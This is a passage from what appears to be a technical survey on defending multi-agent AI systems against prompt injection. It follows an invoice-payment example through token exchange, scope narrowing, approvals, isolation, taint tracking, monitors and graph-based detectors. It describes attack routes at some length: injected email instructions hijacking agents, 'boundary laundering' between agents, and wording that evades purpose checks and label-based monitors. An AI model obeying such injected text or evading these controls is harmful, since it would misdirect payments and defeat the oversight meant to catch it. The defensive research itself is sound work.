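*HDP* (2026), a proposal for recording human authorization, points out that a downstream agent has no standard way to verify that a person authorized an action. An injected instruction therefore looks the same as a properly delegated one.

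### Exchanging a token instead of forwarding it

The established alternative is OAuth token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define. An agent hands in the token it received and gets a different one for the next step. Suppose that an employee in the facilities department asks the orchestrator to pay a cleaning invoice:

1. The employee logs in, and the company's authorization server issues a token that only the orchestrator should accept.
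2. The orchestrator sends this token back to the server with a second token that proves its own identity, and asks for one it can use with the payments agent.
3. The server checks both tokens against the company's policy. It issues a new token that names the employee as the subject, meaning the person the work is for, and the orchestrator as the actor.
4. The payments agent exchanges that token for one addressed to the bank connector, the MCP server through which it reaches the bank. The new token names the payments agent as the current actor and the orchestrator as an earlier one.
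5. The connector checks the signature, addressee, expiry time and scope before it does anything.

A token's audience is the service it is addressed to. A thief who copies the token from step 3 cannot use it at the bank connector, because the connector is not its audience. In the RFC's main example, the new token expires after 60 seconds, which also limits how long a thief could use it.

Requesting a token for several audiences at once weakens this protection, because each scope applies to every audience. A token with the scopes "read" and "pay" for both the order ledger and the bank would permit both actions at both services, even if the task only required reading the ledger and paying through the bank.

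The RFC defines two forms of token exchange, impersonation and delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the employee, so the service cannot distinguish the agent from the person. This is authorized, unlike the attack of the same name. In delegation, the token identifies both the employee and the agent. Delegation is the better choice for agents because the log then shows who acted for whom.

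Under the RFC, however, the earlier actors in that record are "informational only", and services must base access decisions on the token's main contents and the current actor. A bank connector that followed the RFC could log the orchestrator's involvement but could not refuse a payment because of it. The RFC also lets the authorization server issue a token as broad as the one it received. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes the same point about OAuth's delegation mechanisms generally, that recording a chain of delegation does not narrow the authority being delegated.

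Existing specifications do not define a common way to represent actors across the different kinds of OAuth token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft, proposes one.

### MCP's ban on passing tokens through

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies the audience rule to tools. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an agent's software to name the target service when it requests a token, and requires an MCP server to reject tokens issued for any other service. If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token and must not pass on the one it received.

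The invoice company's bank connector therefore needs its own token from the bank. An earlier version, Model Context Protocol (2025), explains that the bank might otherwise trust a forwarded token as if it came from the connector, or assume that the connector had already validated it. Each side would then be relying on a check that the other had not made.

That earlier version already contained the ban. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July 2026 revision as a wider security-hardening pass that turned lessons from confused-deputy failures into firm requirements. But authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and servers that run locally and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment. A company could therefore use MCP for its bank connector and have none of these protections, so an auditor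 should first check whether authorization is switched on.

### Narrowing the scope at each hop

When an agent delegates, it should pass on no more authority than it has, and preferably less. Engineers call this attenuation, and it requires every permission in a derived token to also be in the token it came from.

An authorization server can enforce the rule by comparing the two sets of permissions before it signs the new token. This requires a request to the server at every hop. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) also notes that OAuth was not designed for chains in which each agent delegates to the next. Some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, avoid the extra request by letting whoever holds a token add restrictions to it but not remove them.

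*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, uses an ordinary signed token for a single hop and a chain of Biscuit tokens for longer routes. When a chain is used, each service has to evaluate the rules written in it. *InterSAGE* (2026) avoids the need for a rule engine by comparing sets and checking a signature each time authority is narrowed. *AGENTCAP* (2026) rejects any request for wider authority as malformed before anyone can grant it, and also limits how many times agents may delegate onwards.

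These formats are still far from common use. In *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, Kolhe (2026) wrote in March that no major identity provider supported Macaroons or Biscuits natively. Kolhe works on agent security at Okta, which sells identity services, and argues that companies can apply the same principles with their existing OAuth systems.

Narrowing also can't stop a deputy from misusing its own authority. Kolhe cites Unit 42's session smuggling test and suggests that a research agent with a narrowed token would fail if it tried to buy shares. In that test, though, the financial assistant made the purchase with its own tool after reading the research agent's messages. The research agent needed no permission to trade, so narrowing its token would not have prevented the purchase.

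### A fresh decision at every call

A token shows what the server allowed at the time of issue. Since then, the employee may have left the company, or the clerk may have blocked the supplier. The service therefore needs to check permission again before each action. A policy engine, an ordinary program that compares a request with written rules, should make this check rather than a model that may have read the malicious email.

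*AGENTCAP* checks the chain of delegation backwards from the last agent to the original grant. At every hop, it verifies the signature, that the authority was narrowed, and that no one has revoked that part of the chain. Because it never reuses an earlier result, an agent could not rely on a permission check from start-up, the way the customer support agent does in the joint government guidance.

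A policy engine can also base its decisions on earlier actions. *Bounded Agents* describes a token that lets an agent read documents and send email. Each permission is harmless enough alone, but together they let the agent send confidential data to an outsider, and the token doesn't forbid the combination. The invoice company has a similar pair of permissions, changing account numbers and making payments. Its policy engine could refuse any payment to an account whose number an agent changed during the same task, a rule that no list of permissions could express.

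The policy engine is another component that has to work. If it is unavailable, the company must either stop paying invoices or pay them unchecked. For payments, it should stop, because a late payment usually costs less than a fraudulent one.

### The intersection rule

What should the policy engine allow when a person and two agents all have different limits? The usual answer is only what all of them may do. The effective authority is the intersection of the scope that the user delegated and the permissions of each agent in the chain:

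**effective authority = user's delegated scope ∩ orchestrator's permissions ∩ payments agent's permissions**

Suppose that the invoice company sets these limits for routine payments, with a separate procedure for larger ones:

| | Employee's grant | Orchestrator | Payments agent | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payment | 500 euros | 10,000 euros | 5,000 euros | 500 euros |
| Actions | Pay invoices | Pay invoices, change account numbers | Pay invoices, change account numbers | Pay invoices |
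| Suppliers | Cleaning and stationery firms | All suppliers | All suppliers | Cleaning and stationery firms |

For amounts, the intersection is the smallest limit. An invoice for 600 euros fails because the employee could not have authorized it, even though either agent could handle it alone. The second row covers account numbers, which both agents may change in their other work but not while acting for this employee. An injected instruction to change the cleaning firm's account would fail during this task.

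The rule is harder to apply when an email, rather than a person, starts the task. If the company counts the mail agent as part of the chain, the intersection is empty, because the mail agent isn't allowed to pay anyone. This would block the attack, but also every legitimate invoice. If the company leaves the mail agent out and starts from the orchestrator's own permissions, the limit rises to 5,000 euros and the confused deputy problem returns. The company has to start the chain with a person or a written policy, and treat the email as information about an invoice rather than as a source of authority.

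A limit on each payment also doesn't limit the total. The employee's 500-euro limit would permit one payment of 400 euros and then another. *AIP* can carry a spending ceiling in its tokens, but *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that the ceiling applies to each token separately. Two agents can therefore each hold a narrow token that permits a payment when there is only enough money left for one. To enforce a total limit, the system has to keep a shared balance and deduct each payment from it before the money is sent.

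### A permitted payment to the wrong supplier

Suppose the employee asks the system to pay the cleaning firm 400 euros, and an injected instruction leads the orchestrator to name the stationery firm instead. The policy engine allows the payment because the amount is below 500 euros, the stationery firm is on the employee's list, and paying invoices is a permitted action.

Yang and colleagues require a delegated action to stay within the authority, purpose, resource and scope that the system originally allowed. The payment to the stationery firm fails this test on purpose alone, and the intersection rule has no entry for purpose. The company could add one by having the employee approve the exact payment, which would also meet the four approval requirements in OWASP's April draft:

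1. The bank connector's software takes the supplier, account number, amount and invoice number directly from the payment request.
2. The employee sees these details in a separate app and approves them.
3. The approval service signs the details together with an expiry time and a number that works only once.
4. Before paying, the connector compares the request with the signed approval and refuses if any detail differs.

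If the employee approved 400 euros for the cleaning firm, nobody can use that approval to pay the stationery firm, pay 450 euros or pay twice. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested a similar way of tying an approval to its details, using an invented health insurance claim. Their software stored a fingerprint of the authorized details and checked the details that arrived against it. They changed the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the insurance coverage, the treatment and the permitted action, one at a time, and the software rejected all five changes.

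The separate app matters because an agent that controls the conversation may also control the answer to an approval request. Kolhe recommends asking for approval through a channel that agents cannot reach, such as a push notification. In the BodySnatcher demonstration, the agent asked for confirmation, but the attacker could answer as the impersonated user.

For the same reason, the details on the screen must come from software, not a model. A model's summary could mention the cleaning firm while the request names the stationery firm, and the employee would sign whatever the request contained. Even accurate details help only if the employee reads them. If the orchestrator switched the firms before asking for approval, the screen shows the wrong name and the employee has to notice it. If someone has changed the cleaning firm's account number in the register, the screen shows the right name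 with the wrong number, and few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart.

For routine payments, the policy engine could instead match the supplier and amount to a purchase order, without asking a person for approval. Many companies have more basic problems to fix first. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the US National Security Agency found weaknesses in how companies use MCP, including poor approval workflows and gaps in token handling.

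### Published designs for longer chains

Several research groups have tried to combine these controls for chains of three or more agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that the early designs agree on keeping a record of the chain, narrowing the scope at each hop, tying authority to a task, and producing evidence for an audit. It calls this a shared intuition among a few sources rather than a settled consensus. Researchers have not yet settled how to describe a task precisely enough for a machine and clearly enough for the person approving it.

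The designs with the most detail differ mainly in what they tie an action to:

| | Agentic JWT | SentinelAgent | Insurance-claim prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties an action to | The agent's configuration, its key, the workflow step and the delegation chain | The scope, purpose, policy rules, permitted calls and previous token | The sender, the message, the exact authorization and the expected route |
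| Relies on | An uncompromised software library beside each agent, and an honest identity provider | A central authority service that nobody has compromised | Keys distributed in advance, and honest holders of one shared secret |
| Added time | Under 1 millisecond, according to the abstract | About 20 milliseconds per step | 5.11 milliseconds at the median, excluding the network |
| Attack results | Full results left to a later paper | Blocked 150 of 150 | Rejected 14 of 15 |

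**Agentic JWT** gives separate identities to agents that share one application. A library loaded with each agent computes a checksum of the agent's prompt template, tools and settings. The identity provider compares this checksum with the registered one, checks that the agent is at an approved step in an approved workflow, and then issues a token for that step. The agent signs its request with its own key, so another agent in the same program cannot reuse the token.

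Under this scheme, the mail agent could not obtain a token for making payments, however persuasive the email was. The checksum is much less useful for checking what an agent has read. Goswami acknowledges that the program fills in blanks in a prompt template at run time, and that legitimate text in those blanks is difficult to distinguish from an injection. In the invoice system, the email fills one of these blanks. The company would also have to register an agent again whenever it changed the agent's prompt or tools.

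The evidence is thin so far. The paper reports that a prototype blocked every threat request, but it has no results section to check this against. Goswami's *Secure Intent Protocol* (2026) presents the design as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that standardises OAuth. The draft is dated 27 June and expires on 29 December.

**SentinelAgent** (Patil, 2026) uses a central service to control delegation. It is designed for US government agencies whose agents delegate work across organisations. To delegate, an agent requests a token from the service, which rejects the request if the scope is wider than the agent's own. Each token contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so an investigator can trace the chain back to the person who started it. Each token also lists the calls the agent may make. A proxy blocks any other call, and a separate check blocks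 kinds of output that the task does not need.

The service also checks whether the delegated task fits the purpose of the user's original request, using a keyword filter and a small language model. The model only classifies text and doesn't follow instructions, so an injected command can't take it over, but clever wording can still cause it to misclassify a task. When Patil rephrased 23 malicious tasks to sound innocent, the purpose check caught only 3 of them (13%). This check takes about 15 of the 20 milliseconds needed for each step, while the check on permitted calls takes less than half a millisecond.

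The perfect score calls for some caution because Patil wrote both the defence and the benchmark, and built each category of attack so that one of the checks could catch it. The benchmark also contained 366 legitimate cases that the system correctly allowed. The checks on calls and outputs blocked all 150 attacks without the purpose check. Patil writes that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted call, produced a permitted kind of output and sounded harmless. The 400-euro payment to the stationery firm meets all three conditions.

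**The insurance-claim prototype**, from Donno and colleagues, is the only one of the three that they built and tested specifically for A2A. A patient's agent authorizes a claim, a hospital's agent adds to it, and an insurer's agent decides. Each message carries its immediate sender's signature and evidence of what the patient's agent authorized, because neither can replace the other. These additions increased the message size from 513 to 3,870 bytes, which is unlikely to be a problem for a company paying invoices.

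In the one attack that succeeded, Donno and colleagues added the right to approve reimbursements to the scope that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but never compared one scope with the next. It recorded the chain of delegation without narrowing the authority passed along it, which is the weakness that *Bounded Agents* describes in OAuth. The test covered only one component, and an outsider without the secret that protects the evidence could not have used this attack against the whole system.

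Donno and colleagues then gave the secret to a dishonest hospital agent. The agent raised the maximum claim from 120 to 9,000 euros, produced new evidence, and passed every check. The prototype protected its evidence with a message authentication code, which is created and verified with the same secret, so any agent that could check an authorization could also forge one. To prevent this, the invoice company should have the authorization server sign tokens with a private key and give the agents only the public key. SentinelAgent also uses message authentication codes, but its central service keeps the secret and checks the tokens, so agents cannot sign their own.

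### What revocation cannot recall

If the company discovers the attack and cancels the employee's token, the tokens that the orchestrator and the payments agent obtained through exchange may still work. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. An authorization server can pass a cancellation on, but the standard does not require it. The risk depends on how long the derived tokens last, which is a minute in one of the RFC's examples and an hour in another.

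SentinelAgent cancels a token together with every token derived from it, but how quickly this stops an agent depends on the risk of the action. For high-risk actions, which include financial transactions, the service checks the token on every call, so the first call after cancellation fails. For medium-risk actions, agents check for cancellation at fixed intervals. An agent that made two calls a second and checked every 30 seconds could make about 60 more calls before it stopped. For low-risk actions, the company finds out afterwards from the log that an agent used a cancelled token.

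Cancelling too much is also a risk when several tasks share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a design that cancels individual links between agents. A shared agent stays available as long as one independent route of authorization to it remains valid. The payments agent could therefore keep paying other departments' invoices after the company had cut off the facilities employee's task. But if the attacker had influenced two tasks, cancelling one link would leave the other open.

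None of these controls can undo what an agent has already done with its authority. Cancelling a token does not reverse a completed payment, restore the old number in the supplier register, or remove confidential prices from the memory of the supplier's agent. It also leaves the attacker's text in the case file, where the next agent to read it may act on it with a new, valid token.

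## Separating agents and tracking where information came from

The company can separate its agents so that an attacker's text reaches fewer of them. It can also record where each piece of information came from and stop untrusted information from triggering certain actions.

### Separate runtimes, networks and credentials

A runtime is the environment in which a program runs, such as a container or virtual machine. If all three of the company's agents shared one runtime, an attacker who got the mail agent to run code might also read the payments agent's files and keys. With separate runtimes, the attacker would get only what the mail agent has.

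Each runtime can have its own network segment, a part of the network behind a firewall. Under a deny-by-default rule, the firewall blocks every connection that the company has not listed. The invoice company's list could be short:

| Agent | May connect to | Blocked connections include |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Inbox connector, orchestrator | Bank, supplier register, public web |
| Orchestrator | Mail agent, payments agent, order ledger, supplier's agent | Bank, supplier register |
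| Payments agent | Orchestrator, bank connector, supplier register | Inbox, supplier's agent, public web |

All three also need to reach the language model they run on, which is easy to forget if another company hosts it.

Each agent should have a password store that opens only for its own identity, because a shared store would undo much of the separation. The company can also keep a credential away from the agent altogether. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a design in which the software that checks an outgoing web request can add the credential after the check, so the model has no password to reveal.

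A firewall controls which programs can connect, but not which requests they send each other, so the company also needs a list of approved calls. For example, the orchestrator may request a summary from the mail agent, but the mail agent may only reply, not start a task. The message router should enforce this list, because an injected instruction could override a rule that exists only in an agent's prompt.

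These measures remove routes other than the approved connections, which leaves fewer places to check. They would not stop the malicious email, because its content travels along the approved connections.

### Separate memory and context

Operating systems give each running program its own memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate equivalent in the agents it examined, where successive tool calls shared a single context. The paper suggests giving each tool call only the data it needs, or running each skill in a fresh context.

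If the mail agent summarises forty emails in one context, an instruction hidden in the third could distort the other summaries too. Using a fresh context for each email would confine the damage to one summary, but the agent would no longer notice if two emails from the same supplier gave different account numbers.

Long-term memory involves a similar trade-off. *AgentKernel* (2026) makes each agent's memory private by default and requires explicit sharing. The invoice company could replace its case file with private notes for each agent and a small shared record containing only the invoice number, amount, due date and status. That record would have no field for an attacker's paragraph, but it would also have no field for a useful note that a supplier always sends two invoices in December. Without that note, the payments agent might reject the second invoice as a duplicate.

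Private memory can still leak. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) points out that an agent may include private records in the parameters it sends to an outside tool.

### Following a label from the inbox to the register

Taint tracking attaches a label to data from an untrusted source and copies the label to everything derived from that data. It is part of information-flow control, a field that *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces to work by Denning in 1976. A source is any place where untrusted data can enter, and a sink is an action with consequences, such as a payment. The company's policy states which labels may reach which sinks.

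Suppose an email in the supplier's name contains a new account number, and the inbox connector labels it "unverified email". The label has to survive five steps:

| Step | What should happen to the label | How the system can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The connector fetches the email | The connector attaches the label | The company labels attachments but not message text |
| The mail agent writes a summary | The harness copies the label to the summary | The harness treats the summary as the mail agent's own work |
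| The orchestrator creates a task | The task carries the label | The orchestrator writes the number into an instruction, which the payments agent trusts |
| An agent saves the number in the case file | The file stores the label with the number | The software discards labels when the run ends |
| The payments agent tries to change the register | The register's software reads the label and refuses | The request contains only a supplier and a number |

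The summary is the hardest step to track. In ordinary software, a tracker can follow a value as the program copies it between memory locations, but a language model writes new text, so there is no copy to follow. The cautious solution is to label everything a model writes after it has read labelled text, even if most of the output is unrelated to that text.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes three ways in which a conventional tracker can miss untrusted text. A model may paraphrase the text, the text may influence a decision without appearing in the result, or an agent may store it and use it in a later session. For example, an email might lead the orchestrator to skip the purchase-order check even though none of the email's text appears in the payment request.

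Their tool, NeuroTaint, searches the logs for such influence. It compares texts by meaning, and can replace a suspicious source with neutral text to test whether the agent would still have taken the action. On 400 test scenarios, it scored 0.928 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Fides, an earlier label-based system, scored 0.522. Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint targets, which probably favoured it. NeuroTaint works after the event, so it could help explain a fraudulent payment but not prevent one.

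Fides erases its labels at the end of each run, so a number saved in one run would have no label in a later one. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes attaching the label to the stored memory entry.

Account numbers are easier to track than ideas, because a payment reaches the attacker only if the number arrives intact. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes software that records sensitive values where they enter and recognises them later in another agent's action, without relying on that agent to report their origin. The invoice company could record every account number that arrives by email and check each change to the register against the list. This check would work even if the summary had lost its label. The paper acknowledges that such a record is only as complete as its observation points. A recorder that reads only text could miss a number inside a scanned attachment.

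### Maris and the reference monitor

A reference monitor is a program that checks every relevant action against a policy, then allows or blocks it. Agents cannot bypass or alter the monitor. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) implements one for multi-agent systems.

Under Maris, agents send messages with a declared type and fixed fields instead of free prose. The monitor first checks a message's format, then applies the company's rules. A rule can block a message, hide one of its fields or log a warning. It can also require one action to precede another. In a simulated hospital system, an agent could contact patients only if it or another agent had queried the patient database within the past hour. The invoice company could use the same kind of rule to enforce its 24-hour approval requirement for account changes.

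Cui and colleagues tested Maris on three systems with 20 tasks each, all running on GPT-4o-mini. In two of them, a compromised agent either listened to the group conversation or injected requests for personal data:

| System and attack | Tasks with a leak, without Maris | Tasks with a leak, with Maris | Tasks completed with Maris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, listening | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Hospital, requesting data | 75% | 0% | 100% |
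| Travel booking, listening | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Travel booking, requesting data | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Running time rose by about 5% on average. The supply-chain system slowed by 1.1% and the travel system by 9.3%.

Twenty tasks is a small sample, but ordinary software enforces these rules, so the result should hold as long as each rule names the right field. The greater limitation for the invoice company is that the experiment tested only attacks that tried to obtain data, not whether injected text could make an agent take a harmful action. A message type with a free-text "notes" field could still carry such text.

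### Fixing the sequence of calls in advance

A company can also restrict the order in which agents run. Yang and colleagues cite a defence by Jha, Triedman and colleagues that restricts later calls while the system is running. The paper that presents this defence is also the source of CFH-Hard, the control-flow hijacking case that Yang and colleagues trace.

For a routine invoice, the permitted sequence might be to summarise the email, match the invoice to a purchase order and pay it. Changing an account number isn't in the sequence, so any agent that tried it would fail. A genuine change would need a separate procedure that starts with the clerk.

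CaMeL, a 2025 defence for single agents, sets the sequence of tool calls separately for each request. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the untrusted data, and writes the sequence as a short program. A second model reads the data but has no tools. Injected text can therefore affect the second model's output, but cannot add a step to the program.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether a system is safe if every agent in it uses CaMeL. They built one with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Text planted in the database did not change the first two agents' programs. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted text, into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent's planning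 model read the text as part of a trusted request, so the agent added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It is the loss shown in the third row of the label table, and it happened even though each agent's own protection worked as designed.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction. The software that runs the programs must reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it records where the data values came from. In the invoice system, the instruction might be "Pay this invoice", with the amount and account number passed as data.

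To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted an existing benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in office work, banking, Slack and travel. They made 949 attack attempts for each model and configuration:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
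| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The roughly nine attacks that remained all used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them. However, the attacks did not adapt to the defence, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show the model is immune, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested.

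On 112 ordinary industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. An orchestrator that found midway that an invoice covered two purchase orders could not look up the second unless its program already allowed for that.

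Multi-CaMeL might not stop the invoice attack by itself. If the program already updates the account number when an invoice shows a new one, the attacker doesn't need to add a step, because the data channel will carry the false number as intended. The company would also need a rule that stops the register from accepting a number whose only source is an email. Multi-CaMeL is designed to support such rules, but Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without any. They also studied only systems in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent, which leaves out shared stores like the case file and agents that deal with each other as equals.

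### Copying labels through free text

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lets agents keep writing to each other in prose. A language model assigns labels from a fixed list of seven, such as "credential access" and "external send". Software then passes the labels along with every message, summary and delegation. It holds back irreversible actions until it can check the whole workflow for forbidden combinations, such as a password being sent to an outside address.

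With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp running the defence, the average attack success rate on four benchmarks fell from 69.3% to 12.7%. With five other models (o4-mini, MiMo-v2.5, Kimi-K2.6, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5-mini), it was between 8.0% and 12.0%. These figures can't be compared with those for multi-CaMeL, because many of the SafeFlow tests involve a user who makes a harmful request, whereas the invoice company's employees are honest and the attacker is outside the company.

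To isolate the value of carrying labels between agents, Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven labels cross, and attack success rose from 12.7% to 22.8%. Attack success also averaged 22.7% under three kinds of attack designed to hide or split the evidence that SafeFlow checks for. A model assigns the labels, so clever wording can still make it miss one.

The share of harmless tasks completed fell from about 95% to 90.6%, and false alarms rose from 1.4% to 5.9%. At that rate, the clerk at a company with 300 invoices a week would deal with about 18 false alarms each week.

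### When almost everything carries a label

If every output inherits the labels of all its inputs, nearly all data eventually carries nearly every label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. The invoice system is an extreme case because almost every task begins with an email from outside. If the register and the bank connector rejected all data labelled "unverified email", they would block every legitimate payment as well as the fraud.

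Labels are more useful when each covers less data. *AgentKernel* labels each item in memory separately, because one combined label for a whole session would mark most of it both untrusted and secret. The invoice company could go further and label each field of an invoice. Once ordinary software has matched the amount to a purchase order, the company can remove the "untrusted" label from the amount but keep it on the account number until the clerk has phoned the supplier.

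Removing labels is then a privilege that needs protecting. In SafeFlow, only a fixed rule can release a labelled action, and a model's explanation cannot clear a label. If the orchestrator's model could declare a number verified, an attacker would write the injected text to make it do so.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries from each source. This may suit research reports better than payments, because an account number is a tiny part of a long email but determines who gets the money.

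### Actions outside the monitor's view

Labels and monitors cover only the flows that pass through them. Yang and colleagues find that rewritten text, hidden channels and unmonitored side effects remain harder to govern. Suppose the orchestrator can also edit a spreadsheet that the finance department imports into the bank's website every evening. An attacker's number could then reach the bank without any message to the payments agent. Before relying on a monitor, the company should list everything its agents can write to and find out who or what reads it.

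The company also can't see inside the supplier's systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations agree on common rules. The company can impose labels on its own in the first kind, but depends on the supplier to preserve them in the second. If the orchestrator asked the supplier's agent to confirm an account number labelled "unverified email", the agent could return a signed "confirmed" with no label. The company should keep its own label on the number until the clerk has made the call.

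## Detecting, containing and repairing a compromise

Suppose the invoice company's preventive controls have failed. On Monday, an email in the cleaning firm's name gave a new account number, which passed through the mail agent's summary and the orchestrator's task into the supplier register. The company has since paid three invoices into the new account. On Thursday, the real cleaning firm calls to ask for its money. What the company was recording before Monday largely determines how much the clerk can find out, stop and undo.

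### Reconstructing who acted for whom

An ordinary log might contain the line "payments agent updated supplier 212". That is accurate, but it doesn't show who wanted the change or where the number came from. To reconstruct the incident, the clerk needs entries that record:

- which running copy of which agent acted, with the versions of its model and instructions
- the person or written policy it acted for, and every agent in between
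- the task, and the earlier event that triggered this one
- the source of any value that matters, such as an account number
- the exact tool call, its result and the decision of any policy check
- every read and write of shared memory

These entries can form a provenance graph. Yang and colleagues recommend including attacker-controlled inputs, messages, memory operations, delegation decisions and sensitive actions in it, with links showing which events supplied data, control or authority to others. The clerk can follow the links back from the register to Monday's email, then forward from the email to everything else it reached. The forward search will matter most for the repair because it leads to the case file.

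A link in the graph doesn't prove that the email caused the change. Yang and colleagues suggest testing the path by replaying the task or by removing one part of it. The company could rerun Monday's task in a test copy without the email and see whether the payments agent still changes the number. It would need more than one rerun, because a model may respond differently each time.

### Making a log tamper-evident

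An attacker who can edit the log can hide the route they took. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it. If someone alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

Someone with full control of the log could change an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints. The company should therefore send the newest fingerprint, perhaps every minute, to a separate system that neither the agents nor the log's administrators can change. A rewritten log would not match the saved fingerprint. The attacker could still delete entries made since the last fingerprint was sent.

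A tamper-evident log can also be false or incomplete from the start. If the payments agent writes its own log, a hijacked payments agent can leave out a call. It is safer for the message router, the bank connector and the register's software to write the entries, since every request passes through them. Yang and colleagues list complete logs among the conditions a defence may depend on, and note that broad monitoring concentrates sensitive information in one place. A log with the full text of every invoice therefore needs its own protection.

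### What a detector can see

The company would rather not learn of an attack from an unpaid supplier. A detector is a program that looks for signs of compromise, and what it can find depends on how much of the system it observes:

| What the detector sees | How Monday's attack looks |
|---|---|
| One message | A supplier has a new account number, as honest suppliers sometimes do |
| One agent's history | The payments agent has changed an account number, which is part of its job |
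| The graph of messages and calls | A number from a stranger's email reached the register without a call to the clerk |

The graph gives the clearest picture only if the records behind it are detailed enough. Yang and colleagues note that a monitor covering the whole system may have to rely on less detailed logs than one watching a single agent and its neighbours.

### Graph-based detectors

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats detection as classifying the agents in a graph. After each round of conversation, the software converts what each agent has written into a list of numbers, and does the same for the messages on each link. A graph neural network, which combines information about each agent with information about its neighbours, then estimates how likely each agent is to be under attack. If it flags an agent, the software cuts that agent's outgoing links before the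 next round. The researchers train the neural network on conversations in which they have labelled the attacked agents.

In most tests of G-Safeguard, groups of agents discussed questions from the CSQA, MMLU and GSM8K datasets while some of them spread wrong answers. Other tests used malicious tool instructions from InjecAgent or false documents from PoisonRAG. The attack success rate was the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious responses. For GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in a chain and answering CSQA questions, the rate rose from 29.1% to 45.9% over three rounds without G-Safeguard and fell to 27.5% with it. G-Safeguard mostly stopped the spread, which fits a design that can act only after some agents have gone wrong.

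G-Safeguard did not always help. Tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded more often with it than without it in all four network layouts. In the chain layout, the success rate rose from 20.8% to 29.2%.

A more serious weakness is the dependence on known attacks. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retested G-Safeguard and measured its AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked agent as riskier than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 50%. On one kind of memory attack, G-Safeguard scored 94% to 96% when its training had included such attacks, but 60% to 64% when trained only on prompt injection.

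BlindGuard learns only from normal conversations. Miao and colleagues create examples of abnormal behaviour by adding random noise to the numbers that represent some agents' responses. BlindGuard scored 73% to 79% in the same test but was generally less accurate than G-Safeguard on attacks that G-Safeguard was trained on.

These results are little help in estimating false alarms, because attackers controlled exactly three agents in each test and each detector flagged the three agents with the highest scores. A company doesn't know how many of its agents an attacker controls. If none were compromised, the same rule would still flag three agents, so the invoice company would see all three of its agents flagged.

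The tasks also differ from invoice processing. When several agents answer the same quiz question, an unusual answer stands out. In invoice processing, the mail agent and the payments agent do different work, so their messages differ even when nothing is wrong. Wang and colleagues tested agents with assigned roles and identified more than 80% of attackers, but those agents were also answering quiz questions.

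### Checking a message before delivery

A detector that waits for an agent's response may be too late to stop a payment. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, hold each message back until software has estimated its effect on the system:

1. The software represents each agent's role, memory, tools and past conversations as numbers, and adds the waiting message to its recipient's.
2. A graph neural network passes the effect along the links between agents. Each of its layers stands for about one round of conversation, so the software gets a rough forecast without running the agents' own models.
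3. A second network, which has learned only from attack-free runs, tries to reconstruct the forecast. It does this badly when the forecast is unlike anything in those runs.
4. If the reconstruction error for any agent, or for the system as a whole, exceeds a threshold, the software intervenes.

The whole-system check exists because an attack can look small at each agent. In a six-agent pilot, a tool attack changed no agent's state by more than 3% but changed the combined state by about 52%.

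The threshold comes from the errors in attack-free runs:

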